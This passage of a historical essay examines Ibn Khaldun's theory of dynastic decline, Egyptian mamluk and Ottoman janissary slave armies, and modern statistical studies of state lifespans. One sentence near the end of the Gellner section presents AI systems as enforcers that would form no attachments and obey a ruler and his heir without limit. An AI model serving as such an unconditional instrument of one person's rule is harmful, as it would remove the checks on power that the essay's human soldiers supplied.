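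His argument about memory does not depend on these numbers. The founders lived through hardship. Their children did not, but they watched their parents and keep some of their virtues. They hope the old conditions will return or imagine that they still exist. The grandchildren remember none of this. They deceive people by wearing the right clothes and riding well, but they cannot defend what they have.

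In section 15, Ibn Khaldun describes a dynasty's life again in five stages. These mostly describe how the ruler behaves, while his account of the generations describes the character of the ruling people. He does not match the two schemes, so the way this table lines them up is an inference.

| Generation | The ruling people | The ruler's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| First (years 1–40) | Tough and used to hardship; they share the glory | **Stage 1, conquest:** he takes power with his people and claims nothing for himself alone |
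| Second (years 41–80) | Settled and obedient, but they knew the founders | **Stage 2, monopoly:** he shuts his people out and gathers clients. **Stage 3, leisure:** he builds, balances his accounts and pays his soldiers every month |
| Third (years 81–120) | They have forgotten hardship and cannot defend themselves | **Stage 4, contentment:** he copies his predecessors and keeps the peace. **Stage 5, waste:** he squanders the treasury and promotes unfit followers |

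The boundaries between generations are loose. Ibn Khaldun places the monopoly of glory in the second generation in section 12, but in section 10 he says it may begin with the first ruler or not until the third, depending on how strongly the other families resist.

The schemes also give different reasons for recruiting outsiders. In the second stage, the ruler needs clients because his own people are strong enough to threaten him, whereas by the third generation they are too weak to protect him. Both could happen in the same dynasty, about a lifetime apart, which would fit Ibn Khaldun's distinction between a ruler's early followers and his late ones.

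A dynasty looks its best in the third stage, after the damage has begun. The treasury is full and the soldiers' armour impresses foreign visitors on parade days. Balássy and Sziládi regard this as the state's strongest period, but point out that display, at first a sign of strength, later uses that strength up. They describe the fourth stage as stagnation, in which a ruler who only imitates his ancestors can no longer respond to anything new. Ibn Khaldun is milder, saying only that this ruler is content, lives at peace with other kings and believes that any break with tradition would destroy him.

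The fifth ruler stops inspecting his soldiers and spends their allowances on his own pleasures. He also tries to destroy the great clients he has inherited, who then conspire to withhold their support.

### Taxes and the incentive to work

In his argument about pay, Ibn Khaldun assumes that revenue stays level, but in section 36 he argues that it eventually falls. He says a dynasty raises a large revenue from low tax rates at its beginning and a small revenue from high rates at its end. A new dynasty keeps taxes low because it either follows Islamic law, which allows only a few taxes, or comes from a desert people who are reluctant to take other people's property. Its subjects keep most of what they earn, so they farm and trade more, which leaves more to tax.

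As the court's needs grow, the ruler raises tax rates a little at a time. People come to regard the heavy taxes as a tradition, because nobody can say who introduced them. Eventually the subjects compare what they pay with what they earn and give up. The ruler raises the rates again to make up for the lost revenue, which reduces revenue further.

To continue the invented figures, suppose the subjects produce goods worth 10,000,000 dinars and the ruler takes a tenth, or 1,000,000. He then raises the rate to a quarter, and the discouraged subjects produce only 3,000,000 dinars' worth, so he receives 750,000. If a soldier now costs 40 dinars, the ruler can pay 18,750 men, whereas the founder could pay 50,000. Ibn Khaldun doesn't give these numbers or say at what tax rate people stop working.

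Economists like this part of the book best. In *Ibn Khaldun's Theory of Taxation and its Relevance Today*, Islahi (2010) presents it as a case for taxes low enough that people still want to work and are happy to pay. That is a fair reading of section 36, but in section 40 Ibn Khaldun also argues against a thrifty court. He calls the dynasty the greatest market of all. If the ruler hoards his money or cuts allowances, his courtiers stop spending, trade slumps and the taxes on trade fall. A ruler late in the dynasty therefore loses revenue whether he raises taxes or cuts spending.

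The ruler may try to earn the money himself by going into farming or trade. Ibn Khaldun calls this a great error in section 38. No merchant can compete with a buyer who is far richer than everyone else and whom nobody dares to outbid. The ruler forces farmers to sell to him at low prices, then forces merchants to buy from him at high prices, leaving them with stock they can sell only at a loss. When they go out of business, he loses their taxes, which were worth far more to him than his trading profits.

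### Injustice and the owl's villages

Ibn Khaldun counts all this as injustice. In section 41 he uses the word not only for theft but also for unjustified taxes, forced labour and any duty that the religious law does not require. He ranks forced labour among the worst kinds because most people have nothing to live on except their work. He says that only people with power can commit injustice in this sense, and that nobody can punish them. In his view, this is why the religious law contains repeated warnings against it, meant to persuade the powerful to restrain themselves.

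Ibn Khaldun illustrates the danger with a story about the Persian king Bahram, who heard an owl and asked his chief priest what it was saying. The priest replied that a female owl had demanded twenty ruined villages in return for marriage, and that her suitor had promised her a thousand if Bahram went on ruling. He explained that the king had taken farms from the people who worked them and given the land to courtiers, who neither cultivated it nor paid tax on it. The remaining farmers had to make up the missing tax, so they left. Money ran short, soldiers perished, and neighbouring kings began to covet the realm.

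The effects of injustice take time to appear. A large city can withstand a great deal of it, and a new dynasty may take over before anyone notices the loss. According to Section 49, the delay is even longer because the population keeps growing for a generation or two after kind government begins and peaks just as the dynasty is failing. Then people stop cultivating the land, little grain is stored, and a bad harvest leads to famine.

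A delay this long is plausible, but it makes the fiscal argument hard to check. A rich country under a harsh ruler might be evidence against Ibn Khaldun, or the harm might not have arrived yet.

### Soldiers and money

Section 45 brings the military and fiscal arguments together. Ibn Khaldun says royal authority rests on soldiers, whose strength comes from group solidarity, and on money, which pays for the soldiers and everything else a ruler needs. A dynasty disintegrates when these two foundations fail.

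Ibn Khaldun says the soldiers fail first. Once the ruler has humiliated or killed his relatives and relies on clients, other groups see that he is isolated and grow bold, so he persecutes them too. The survivors forget their old ties and serve as hired soldiers. They are too few to garrison the frontiers, and rebels gather where the garrisons are thin.

A ruler with unreliable soldiers has to spend more on them, so the two failures begin to make each other worse. He suspects his tax collectors of keeping some of the revenue, and they denounce one another out of envy. He tortures them and takes their money, and when that runs out he takes money from his other rich subjects. By now he would rather buy off his enemies than fight them, so he never has enough money.

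His officials see what is coming, and according to section 39, many try to escape abroad with their fortunes. Few succeed, and a foreign ruler usually robs those who do. The Umayyads of Spain did not even let their people make the pilgrimage to Mecca, for fear that the pilgrims would fall into Abbasid hands.

### Why reform fails

Ibn Khaldun thinks nobody can cure this condition. In section 44 he imagines a politically alert member of the dynasty who notices the symptoms, blames them on his predecessors' negligence and sets out to repair the damage. Custom prevents this. He grew up among men who wore silk, put gold on their weapons and kept the public at a distance, so if he put on coarse clothes and mixed with the people, everyone would think him mad. Giving up pomp would also be dangerous, because pomp keeps the subjects in awe once solidarity has gone, and they would grow bold without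 it.

The story of the owl is evidence against this. King Bahram listened to the priest, returned the farms to their owners and took charge of his own affairs. The farmers went back to work, the taxes came in, the army recovered and the realm prospered. So money, one of the two foundations, does seem to be repairable. Ibn Khaldun might say that Bahram acted before solidarity had gone, but there is nothing about solidarity in the story.

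In section 46, Ibn Khaldun allows that a dynasty that has lost its outer provinces can partly repair itself by adjusting its army and budget to the smaller territory. He says a ruler who manages this is in a way the founder of a new state. One of his examples is al-Mu'tadid, who became caliph in 892 and granted the outlying regions to the governors who had already seized them. The same troubles then return in the smaller realm, and it contracts again. By the end, he writes, the caliphs controlled an area "smaller than the ring around the moon".

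This account is better than the flat statement that senility is incurable, and it fits the Abbasids' partial recovery after 870. But Ibn Khaldun can also dismiss a recovery as a dying dynasty's last show of power, which he compares to a wick that flares up just before it goes out. Nobody can tell a last show of power from a real recovery until the dynasty has fallen or survived.

### How a dynasty falls

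The first visible sign of senility is usually a split. Section 43 describes how a ruler who kills possible rivals frightens his surviving relatives, who flee to distant provinces where his authority is already weak. After the Abbasids overthrew his family, the Umayyad prince Abd al-Rahman escaped to Spain and founded a separate state there. Idris, another refugee, founded one in Morocco. Governors can also break away. They keep the taxes, pass the province on to their children or clients, and have no reason to attack the capital because they already have what they want.

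The centre falls to a challenger, a rival group from inside or outside the realm that can take power from a weakened dynasty. In section 47 the challenger is a rebel from a neighbouring people who has a cause to preach or a strong group behind him. He rarely wins quickly because, according to section 48, many of his followers still half believe they owe obedience to the old dynasty, and stories of its horses and weapons alarm them. He also knows little about the dynasty's real condition, since years of hostility have cut off contact. He fights indecisive battles and waits until its weakness is obvious. The Abbasids' supporters spent ten years or more in Khurasan before they defeated the Umayyads.

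The greatest conquest in Ibn Khaldun's history does not fit this pattern. The early Muslims defeated the Persians and the Byzantines within three or four years of the Prophet's death. He recognizes the problem and answers that the victory was a miracle, and that miracles are not evidence about ordinary affairs. He could have given a less drastic answer, since the same chapter mentions the Muslims' willingness to die for their faith.

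A senile dynasty can survive if nobody challenges it. Section 12 says that dynasties last about 120 years unless, by chance, nobody attacks them. By Ibn Khaldun's reasoning, senility makes a dynasty unable to resist, and the date of its fall depends on when a challenger attacks. A few lines after giving the 120-year figure, he also writes that an end which is due cannot come an hour early or late, but that is piety more than analysis.

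In the meantime, such a dynasty survives because its subjects are used to obeying it. Ibn Khaldun adds in section 45 that hired soldiers are then enough to keep order, and that the dynasty may even be safer from revolt than before. He still expects it to die eventually, but the only reason he offers is a comparison with a body that loses its heat for lack of food.

### The cycle as a chain of causes

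Ibn Khaldun never sets out the whole cycle in one place, so the numbered chain below is a reconstruction from chapters 2 and 3. Links 3 and 5 both follow from the conquest in link 2 and happen in parallel, and links 6 and 7 make each other worse.

1. **Solidarity.** People who live together and face danger together become willing to fight and die for one another.
2. **Conquest.** The group with the strongest solidarity masters its neighbours, grows and takes royal authority from a weakened dynasty.
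3. **Monopoly.** The ruler claims power and glory for himself, and his own people become his rivals and later lose heart.
4. **Replacement.** He relies on clients and hired soldiers instead, whose bond with him is weaker.
5. **Softening.** The ruling people's descendants grow up in comfort and lose the will and the habits needed to fight.
6. **Rising cost.** Luxury and unreliable soldiers push spending above revenue, and the ruler can afford fewer troops.
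7. **Extraction.** He raises taxes and seizes property, his subjects lose the incentive to work, and revenue falls.
8. **Contraction.** With too few soldiers and too little money, he loses the outer provinces to governors, relatives and rebels.
9. **Overthrow.** A challenger with fresh solidarity takes the centre, and the cycle begins again at link 3. If no challenger comes, the old dynasty lingers on through its subjects' habit of obedience.

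## Slave soldiers and the other ways rule has outlasted solidarity

Ibn Khaldun allows several exceptions to his cycle. Chapter 3 of *The Muqaddimah* begins by arguing that nobody wins royal authority without group solidarity, but section 2 is headed "When a dynasty is firmly established, it can dispense with group feeling". A family needs solidarity to take power, but it may keep power because its subjects are used to obeying, because there are no rival tribes, or because it brings in new soldiers from outside.

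Egypt's rulers had built a system for producing slave soldiers. They bought boys abroad and raised them as soldiers who would be loyal to the man who had paid for them, which came closer to manufacturing enforcers than anything an earlier government had done.

### Habit, quiet countries and new soldiers

In section 2, the subjects of an old family treat obedience like a revealed book that nobody may alter, and this habit kept powerful ministers off the Abbasid throne. In section 3, a prince who breaks away from the capital can settle in a distant province where people already revere his family, and they will set up a dynasty for him. They ask for no share in his rule because they believe that only his family can rule.

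This habit does little to protect a dynasty from outsiders. The Abbasid caliphs kept their title while the Daylamites and then the Seljuk Turks controlled them, but the Mongols later killed the caliph and ended the dynasty. In Spain, after the Umayyads had lost their Arab support, minor princes divided the country, gave themselves royal surnames and relied on clients and Berber tribes. Then the Almoravids, a Berber dynasty with strong solidarity, crossed the sea and removed them.

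The Spanish princes are an odd example for a section about habit, since they were upstarts whom nobody had grown up obeying. Ibn Khaldun says they were safe for a time because Spain had no tribes left to challenge them. That explanation belongs with his argument in section 9 that each tribe in a country has its own solidarity and thinks itself strong enough to rebel. He says the ancient Israelites never ruled Syria securely because Canaanites, Edomites, Amalekites and many others lived there, and the spirit of opposition spread to the Israelites themselves.

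By Ibn Khaldun's day, Syria and Egypt had no such groups, and a dynasty there needed little solidarity. He writes that "Egypt has a sultan and subjects" and calls royal authority there most peaceful and firmly rooted.

Two amirs, or senior officers, deposed Barquq, the sultan of Egypt who gave Ibn Khaldun his first post in Cairo, though Barquq later regained the throne. In the same passage, Ibn Khaldun says that rule in Egypt circulates among the Turkish leaders and their groups, from one branch to another. He evidently thought a country could be quiet while its leaders replaced one another.

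The third exception is the recruitment of hardier outsiders, which gave the Almohads "another, new life". Ibn Khaldun says in section 11 that such recruitment "could prove a cure" for senility, at least until God decides otherwise. His main example is again Egypt, whose rulers preferred newly bought slaves to the sons of earlier ones because the sons had grown up in comfort as members of a ruling class.

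This is hard to reconcile with section 14, where Ibn Khaldun says that clients cannot keep a dynasty going by themselves. He compares them to branches without roots once the dynasty's founders are gone, because they have never had authority of their own. But when he reached Egypt in 1382, former slaves and their descendants had governed it for 132 years, longer than the 120 he gives a typical dynasty. His comparison fails in Egypt because the clients had stopped supporting somebody else's dynasty and had taken the state for themselves.

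### How Egypt made its soldiers

The word *mamluk* means "one owned". Petry's *The Mamluk Sultanate* quotes a description of the system from the *Kitab al-Ibar*, the history that the *Muqaddimah* introduces. Ibn Khaldun writes that slave merchants bring the recruits to Egypt in batches, "like sand-grouse to the watering places". Government buyers inspect the recruits and bid above their value. The recruits live in barracks and study the Qur'an until they have a firm grasp of it, then train in archery, fencing, riding and the lance. When the masters judge the recruits ready to fight and even die for them, they double the recruits' pay and increase their grants of land revenue. Some reach high office, and a few become sultan.

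Most recruits came from the steppe north of the Black Sea and, later, from Circassia in the Caucasus. Some were war captives, and others had been sold by their families. They usually had no relatives in Egypt when they arrived.

Mamluks were enslaved only temporarily. A. N. Poliak, in an essay reprinted in *Muslims, Mongols And Crusaders* (2005), writes that from the time of Nur al-Din, a twelfth-century ruler of Syria, masters had to free every mamluk who came of age. An adult mamluk therefore served as a freedman, with an obligation to the man who had bought, raised and freed him.

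In principle, a mamluk's son could not inherit his father's rank. The son was free from birth and had a family in Egypt, so he lacked the isolation that was supposed to make his father reliable. Such sons had their own unit within the free cavalry, which had far less power than the sultan's own mamluks. New boys from abroad filled the places the fathers left.

This design dealt with two causes of decline in Ibn Khaldun's cycle. The recruits had no kinsmen who could claim a share of the throne, and they had grown up in hardship on the steppe rather than in the comfort that ruins a conqueror's grandchildren. The army could keep buying recruits raised this way, whereas a ruling people has to rely on its own descendants. Ibn Khaldun saw this second advantage. He writes that the recruits arrive with nomadic virtues that city life has not spoiled, and that one intake follows another, so that the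 kingdom flourishes with "the freshness of youth".

Ibn Khaldun goes much further and says that slavery hides a divine blessing. In his account, the Abbasids had sunk into luxury and the Mongols had destroyed the caliphate, so God rescued Islam by sending the Turks to defend it. This sounds like flattery, since the mamluk sultan Barquq had appointed him senior judge of one of the schools of Islamic law. Petry does not think Ibn Khaldun was thanking anyone for a refuge, and the mamluks had in fact stopped the Mongols. But Ibn Khaldun kept revising the history in Cairo while he held official posts, so gratitude is hard to rule out. Section 11 makes the same military point without mentioning a blessing, so it is better evidence of what he thought.

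### Loyalty to the master and to each other

The standard account of how this upbringing shaped a soldier's loyalties comes from David Ayalon, an Israeli historian best known for his studies of military slavery (Amitai 1999, *David Ayalon, 1914-1998*). In an article on the structure of the mamluk army, also in *Muslims, Mongols And Crusaders*, Ayalon writes that a mamluk was bound both to the master who had bought and freed him and to his *khushdashiya*, the men whom the same master had owned and freed.

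A sultan's own mamluks held power only while he reigned, and he needed their support to stay on the throne. Sultan Barsbay, who ruled from 1422 to 1438, used to say that only his own mamluks carried out his orders.

By Ibn Khaldun's principles, the bond between comrades is asabiyya, or group solidarity. The masters wanted soldiers who belonged to no group, but the recruits formed one in the barracks, as the caliphs' guard had done at Samarra four centuries earlier.

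Petry explains why such a group would turn to politics. Training made the recruits competitive, and isolation made them despise civilians and also fear them, because civilians greatly outnumbered them. They came to see themselves as a privileged caste whose protection of the state entitled them to an outsized share of its money. Since nobody else had comparable military power, they could take that share.

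### The coup of 1250

Al-Salih Ayyub, a sultan of Egypt from the family of Saladin, built the regiment that overthrew his dynasty. Branches of the family were quarrelling throughout Syria, and ethnic factions divided his army in Cairo, so he imported more than 1,000 mamluks from the steppe as a personal bodyguard. He is a clear example of the ruler Ibn Khaldun described, who turns to outsiders for protection from his own people.

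Al-Salih died in 1249, the year Louis IX of France invaded the Nile Delta. His son Turan Shah came from northern Mesopotamia to claim the throne. The mamluks defeated the French and captured their king, but it became clear that Turan Shah meant to replace his father's mamluk officers with his own men. The officers killed him on 2 May 1250.

The soldiers Turan Shah inherited had been loyal to his father, al-Salih, who had bought and raised them, but they did not feel the same loyalty to his son. Turan Shah also threatened their careers just after they had saved the country, when they were at their strongest.

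At first the officers did not know what to put in the dynasty's place. They considered offering the throne to a member of Saladin's family in Syria, then chose al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, a former slave. Rival units objected that only a member of the old dynasty could rule. When Aybak, the head of the regiment, became sultan, he had to share the title with a prince from that dynasty, and he married the widow. The officers had killed a sultan, but the habit of obedience described in section 2 was evidently still strong enough that they looked for one of his relatives to reign beside them.

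It did not protect anyone for long. Aybak was murdered in 1257, and rumour blamed Shajar al-Durr. She was dead within a week, allegedly killed by his supporters. Qutuz, another officer from the regiment, deposed Aybak's adolescent son in 1259 and defeated a Mongol army at Ayn Jalut in Palestine on 3 September 1260. He then denied several officers the rewards they had expected, and they killed him on the way home.

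Baybars, one of the killers, became sultan. He demanded oaths of loyalty from the others, who swore only after he recognised their rights as his peers. He was first among armed equals, which is roughly where Ibn Khaldun says the founder of a tribal dynasty begins.

S. Andreski, quoted in *The Strategic Rationale for Military Slavery*, writes that Muslim rulers often used slaves and mercenaries against powerful magnates, and that these troops frequently revolted and sometimes replaced both the rulers and the nobles. Egypt's mamluks took over more completely than most, and their sultanate lasted until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

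### Why every new sultan started again

Sultans were insecure even though the state was durable. Between 1467 and 1468 alone, Yalbay and Timurbugha each came to the throne and lost it. New sultans had the same problem that had led to Turan Shah's killing. Each had only a handful of mamluks of his own and faced at least 1,000 men, sometimes several thousand, who had been devoted to his predecessor. Buying and training enough replacements took years.

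In the meantime, according to Ayalon, the new sultan would usually imprison or exile the leaders of the old corps and transfer others to the service of the amirs. He would buy his predecessor's youngest slaves, who had not yet been freed, and have them finish their training as his own. Particularly in the later period, he would also evict the old corps from the barracks in the Cairo Citadel, which dominated the capital, and move his own men in. He would promote his men slowly, starting with the lower ranks, because he could not do without experienced officers.

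A Mamluk sultan relied for help on his former comrades and on soldiers of sultans before his predecessor, who wanted revenge on the men who had displaced them. He could not trust either group as he trusted the mamluks he had raised himself. When he died, his successor would displace those mamluks in turn.

Ibn Khaldun's second stage, in which the ruler pushes away the people who won him the throne, happened in Egypt once every reign. In his theory the quarrel destroys the dynasty, but in Egypt it destroyed a faction and the state survived. This was probably because the winners and losers were all products of the same system, though this is an inference from Ayalon's account. A faction that had lost its barracks wanted them back and had no reason to want the barracks abolished. Egypt also had no large tribal group within it that could take advantage of the quarrel (section 9).

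### The family returns

Historians now doubt that the mamluks were as cut off from family as Ayalon believed. He described a "one generation nobility", in which sultans and amirs did not pass on rank or property to their sons. But Yosef (2012), in *Mamluks and Their Relatives in the Period of the Mamluk Sultanate (1250–1517)*, points out that the family of the sultan Qalawun ruled as a hereditary dynasty from 1279 to 1382.

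Some mamluks were also reunited with their relatives. Yosef lists ten amirs from before 1382 whose families came to live in the sultanate, and all ten had marriage ties to the house of Qalawun. The first was Salar, a Mongol captive whose daughter married a grandson of Qalawun in 1299. Salar's relatives arrived in 1305 and became amirs at once, without working their way up. The sons of such favourites had a good chance of becoming amirs too.

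Broadbridge (2011), in *Sending Home for Mom and Dad*, likewise argues that biological family, including the relatives they had left behind, may have mattered far more to individual mamluks than scholars acknowledge. According to *The Dynastic Impulse*, between 1250 and 1290 the first mamluk rulers and their rivals were already trying to join existing dynastic families or create new ones.

These findings weaken the claim that the system abolished kinship more than they weaken Ayalon's account of the ordinary soldier. Yosef himself says the privileges went to a small group of favourites, while most mamluks rarely started a family before thirty. His evidence shows most clearly that the sultans themselves broke the rule, by taking their favourites from an army of men without relatives and making them relatives by marriage.

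Yosef also finds that the ties between master and slave, and among comrades, gained prestige after 1382, when Circassian mamluks took over and inheritance counted for less. Ibn Khaldun arrived in Egypt that year, and he may have praised the system as he did partly because he saw it at its purest.

### The janissaries

The Ottoman sultans also had a slave infantry corps, the janissaries, which dated from the fourteenth century. Officials periodically took boys from Christian families, mostly in the Balkans, in a levy called the *devshirme*. The boys converted to Islam, worked for Turkish farming families while they learned the language, and then trained for the corps. The most promising went to the palace schools instead and could become grand vizier.

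Unlike Egypt's mamluks, these boys were the ruler's own subjects, and they served the Ottoman dynasty rather than one man's household. A new sultan therefore inherited an army instead of having to buy one, but he had to keep it content, and by custom that included a payment when he came to the throne.

Osman II failed to keep the janissaries content. He blamed them for a disappointing campaign against Poland in 1621, and in 1622 he announced a pilgrimage to Mecca. Like the guards who killed Turan Shah, the soldiers concluded that their ruler was about to replace them. They believed he really meant to raise a new army in Anatolia and Syria and use it against them. They rebelled and put his uncle Mustafa back on the throne, and Osman, who was seventeen, was strangled in an Istanbul fortress.

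But the janissaries replaced an Ottoman with another Ottoman, while the mamluks took the throne themselves. The best explanation in Ibn Khaldun's terms is the habit of obedience. By 1622 the Ottoman family had ruled for more than three centuries, and hardly anyone could imagine a sultan from outside it, so a janissary who claimed the throne would have had almost everyone against him.

The corps gradually lost the isolation that had justified it. Early rules had kept serving janissaries from marrying, but by the late sixteenth century many had wives and trades in the city, and their sons were joining the corps. The levy largely lapsed during the seventeenth century. In 1807 janissary auxiliaries led a revolt that deposed Selim III, who had created a rival army on European lines. Mahmud II prepared more carefully. When the janissaries rebelled against another new force in 1826, he relied on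 loyal artillery troops to bombard their barracks, killed thousands and abolished the corps.

### Decline, or a change in who held power?

Some Ottomans read this as Ibn Khaldun's cycle at work on an institution, with hard recruits giving way to soft sons and the state decaying along with them. Seventeenth-century writers such as Katib Çelebi and Naima drew on his ideas to diagnose their empire, and older European histories told a similar story of decline that began soon after Suleiman the Magnificent died in 1566.

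Most specialists have since rejected that story. The empire lasted another three and a half centuries and changed its tax system, army and provincial government several times in that period. Baki Tezcan, in *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010), argues that the janissaries' growing ties to urban society made them a check on the sultan's power. He sees Osman's fall as part of a struggle over whether a sultan could rule without limits.

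Tezcan may be too generous to soldiers who strangled a teenager to protect their jobs, but his argument makes it hard to treat their marriages and shops simply as corruption. The janissaries became less dependable servants of the sultan as they formed closer ties with the people he ruled, but those ties may have been good for the state. Kennedy blamed the weakness of the late Abbasids on guards who had no such ties.

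### Gellner's answer to Ibn Khaldun

Ernest Gellner, a philosopher and anthropologist, treats slave corps as an answer to Ibn Khaldun's problem. In *Muslim Society* (1981) he accepts much of the theory for North Africa, where tribes supplied the cohesion that townspeople lacked. The Ottoman Empire does not fit the theory, because it stayed strong and stable for far longer than three or four generations. Gellner argues that it drew its cohesion from an elite of slaves whom it recruited one by one and trained for war and government. He compares them to the guardians in Plato's *Republic*, who give up private families and property so that they will serve the city.

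In *Nations and Nationalism* (1983), Gellner extends the idea to other agrarian states. A king worries that an official will use his post to enrich his sons and cousins, so he appoints people who have no family or cannot help them, such as eunuchs, celibate priests, foreigners and slaves.

Gellner is right that a ruler can obtain disciplined soldiers without a tribe, and this is a serious correction to Ibn Khaldun, whose cycle depends on solidarity being scarce outside the desert. But slave soldiers served the state much better than they served its ruler. Recruits who had lost their kin formed a solidarity of their own, and it was strongest among the armed men who lived closest to the ruler. The mamluk regime could therefore last for 267 years while its sultans were repeatedly overthrown.

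A ruler who wanted more than this would need enforcers who formed no attachment to one another and who would obey his heir as fully as they had obeyed him. The janissaries partly met the second condition, since they served whichever Ottoman held the throne, but no group of people who lived and fought together could be expected to form no attachments. By inference, an AI enforcer would differ from a mamluk in both respects.

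## Whether dynasties and states have followed the cycle

The Mamluk sultanate lasted 267 years and the Ottoman Empire far longer, but a defender of Ibn Khaldun can point to short-lived dynasties in response. Since 2011, several researchers have instead compared the start and end dates of dozens or hundreds of states. These dates can show whether states become more likely to fall as they get older, but not why. Two states could last equally long even if one fell because its rulers lost their solidarity and the other because its soil wore out, so the claim that lost solidarity causes the decline needs a separate test.

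### Do states become more fragile with age?

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, used data spanning more than three millennia and found that the lifetimes of empires fit a "memoryless" exponential distribution, in which the risk of collapse does not depend on age. An empire that has stood for 200 years is then as likely to fall next year as one that has stood for 20. Ibn Khaldun's 120-year lifespan for dynasties implies a different pattern, in which most survive their first generation and few last much beyond their third.

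His data came from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who had recorded the size and dates of ancient empires up to about 600 CE. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* lists all 41 of them, and they lasted 215 years on average. If the risk of collapse is constant, an empire's chance of surviving for *t* years is $e^{-t/215}$. For Ibn Khaldun's limit of 120 years, this is $e^{-0.558}$, or about 57%. More than half of all empires should therefore outlive his limit, and about a third should last twice as long.

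The table compares this prediction with the 41 empires, using the durations in Discover's list.

| Lasted at least | Expected with a constant risk | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 34 of 41 | 40 |
| 80 years | 28 | 34 |
| 120 years | 23 | 23 |
| 240 years | 13 | 14 |
| 360 years | 8 | 7 |

From 120 years onwards, a constant risk of ending fits the data very well, which counts against Ibn Khaldun. But only one empire ended in its first 40 years, whereas about seven would have under a constant risk. Of the 34 empires that reached 80 years, eleven ended before 120, nearly twice the expected proportion. Those years correspond to the third generation, when Ibn Khaldun says dynasties fall.

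This is weak evidence. The list has only eleven cases, and four of them are listed as lasting exactly one century, which looks like rounding. The list also dates each empire from its "adulthood", so it probably leaves out states that failed while they were still growing.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, and half lasted more than 210. He found that an exponential distribution fits, with a p-value of 0.71 on a standard statistical test. As he notes, a high value only means that the test found no significant departure from the curve. The test was also lenient, because he estimated the curve's one parameter from the same data. On an exponential curve with his average, about 67% of empires would last more than 120 years.

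Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found instead that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. They used survival analysis, which here estimates the risk of ending at each age among states that still exist. The sample was 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), which reports a similar pattern in Europe, China and the early Americas. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years and never levels off in this way. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) adds that the researchers found the same rise and plateau in a second database, Seshat, which covers 291 polities.

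A smaller study, Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, also supports ageing. It finds that civilizations between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE show Type I survivorship, in which most deaths come late in life. But a civilization is much harder to define than a state, and its end is hard to date.

Scheffer and colleagues have better evidence than Arbesman because their sample is larger and they examined risk by age directly. The two results also partly agree. Fewer of Arbesman's empires ended young than a constant risk would predict, and Scheffer and colleagues found a roughly constant risk for states older than two centuries.

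The levelling off has at least two possible explanations. Old states may stop getting weaker. Or every state may keep weakening, but the frailest fall first, so the states that survive to 250 years are mostly ones that were unusually strong to begin with. The average risk could then stay flat even though each state was still weakening. Dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

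Ibn Khaldun's claim holds up only in a weaker form: a young state has an advantage that it loses over several generations. A dynasty does not have a natural lifespan of 120 years.

### Provinces lost before the fall

Ibn Khaldun also says that a declining dynasty loses its outer provinces before its centre. Ciliberti's data allow a rough check. He measured an empire's size by counting the modern countries it covered, and divided each empire's life into equal fractions so that he could average sizes across empires.

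The average empire grew for the first 80% of its life and shrank over the last 20%. Nearly all of that shrinkage came from empires that lasted more than about three centuries. Shorter-lived empires grew to about one and a half times their starting size, stayed there, and then collapsed.

The empires that lasted closest to the lifespan Ibn Khaldun gave dynasties are the ones that show no contraction. The measure is crude, since it would miss the loss of half of Anatolia if an empire still held part of modern Turkey. But it suggests that many states fell all at once, as Persia did after losing Ctesiphon, and that the slow retreat of the Abbasids was less typical than Ibn Khaldun supposed.

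### Empires, states and dynasties

Ibn Khaldun's dawla is made up of a ruling house, a group and a state, which can end at different times, so none of these lists quite matches it. Arbesman's data list Rome as one empire for four centuries, although several families ruled it in that time. Ciliberti's source lists every Chinese dynasty as a separate empire.

In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains how he compiled the data behind the 2023 survival analysis. He defines a state as a set of central institutions that take resources from a population in a given territory and impose rules on it. The start and end dates are rough expert judgments of when a major change took place. An ending may be a complete collapse, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a new Chinese dynasty after a coup. Kemp's list of remaining improvements includes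 separating real collapses from changes of elite.

The ancient kingdom of Elam, in what is now Iran, shows how much these choices matter. It lasts 1,000 years in Arbesman's data, longer than any other empire, and around 2,000 in Ciliberti's. Kemp left it out, along with 29 other polities whose dates or statehood were too doubtful. Removing Elam alone from Arbesman's list lowers the average lifespan from 215 years to 196.

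Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes a stricter version of Kemp's dataset, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. This definition is better for studying collapse but worse for testing Ibn Khaldun's theory, which is about how dynasties fall. If a tribe takes the capital, kills the royal family and governs from the same palace, the dynasty has ended even though the state never lost its independence.

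Lists of dynasties come closest to the unit Ibn Khaldun used. Chi Xu, who worked on the 2023 study, told Washington State University that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years across two millennia. An upper limit is closer to what Ibn Khaldun described than a constant risk is, but this one is about two and a half times as long as his.

*The Contemporary Significance of Ibn Khaldun for Decolonial Sociology* (Alatas, 2020) dates three dynasties from Ibn Khaldun's own region: the Almoravids (1053–1147), the Almohads (1147–1275) and the Marinids (1213–1524). They lasted 94, 128 and 311 years. The first two lifespans are close to Ibn Khaldun's figure of 120, but the Marinids lasted much longer, even if their dynasty ended in 1465, when rebels in Fez killed the last sultan. Ibn Khaldun had served at the Marinid court, and by Alatas's dates the dynasty was already 164 years old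 when he wrote the *Muqaddimah*. Three cases can't settle whether dynasties follow his cycle, but they suggest where he may have got his figure.

### How long rulers kept their thrones

The length of individual rulers' reigns also bears on what happened when kings replaced their own people with slave soldiers. In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney (2013) compared how long Christian kings in western Europe and Muslim rulers stayed in power before 1500. Their reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but after that the Christian kings' reigns grew longer than the Muslim rulers'.

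Blaydes and Chaney attribute the difference to how each side raised its armies. A European king got his soldiers from landholding nobles, who could bargain with him and restrain him. They argue that this made him safer, because nobles who could win concessions had less reason to overthrow him. A sultan who imported mamluks did not need local notables for his army, so they had little to bargain with.

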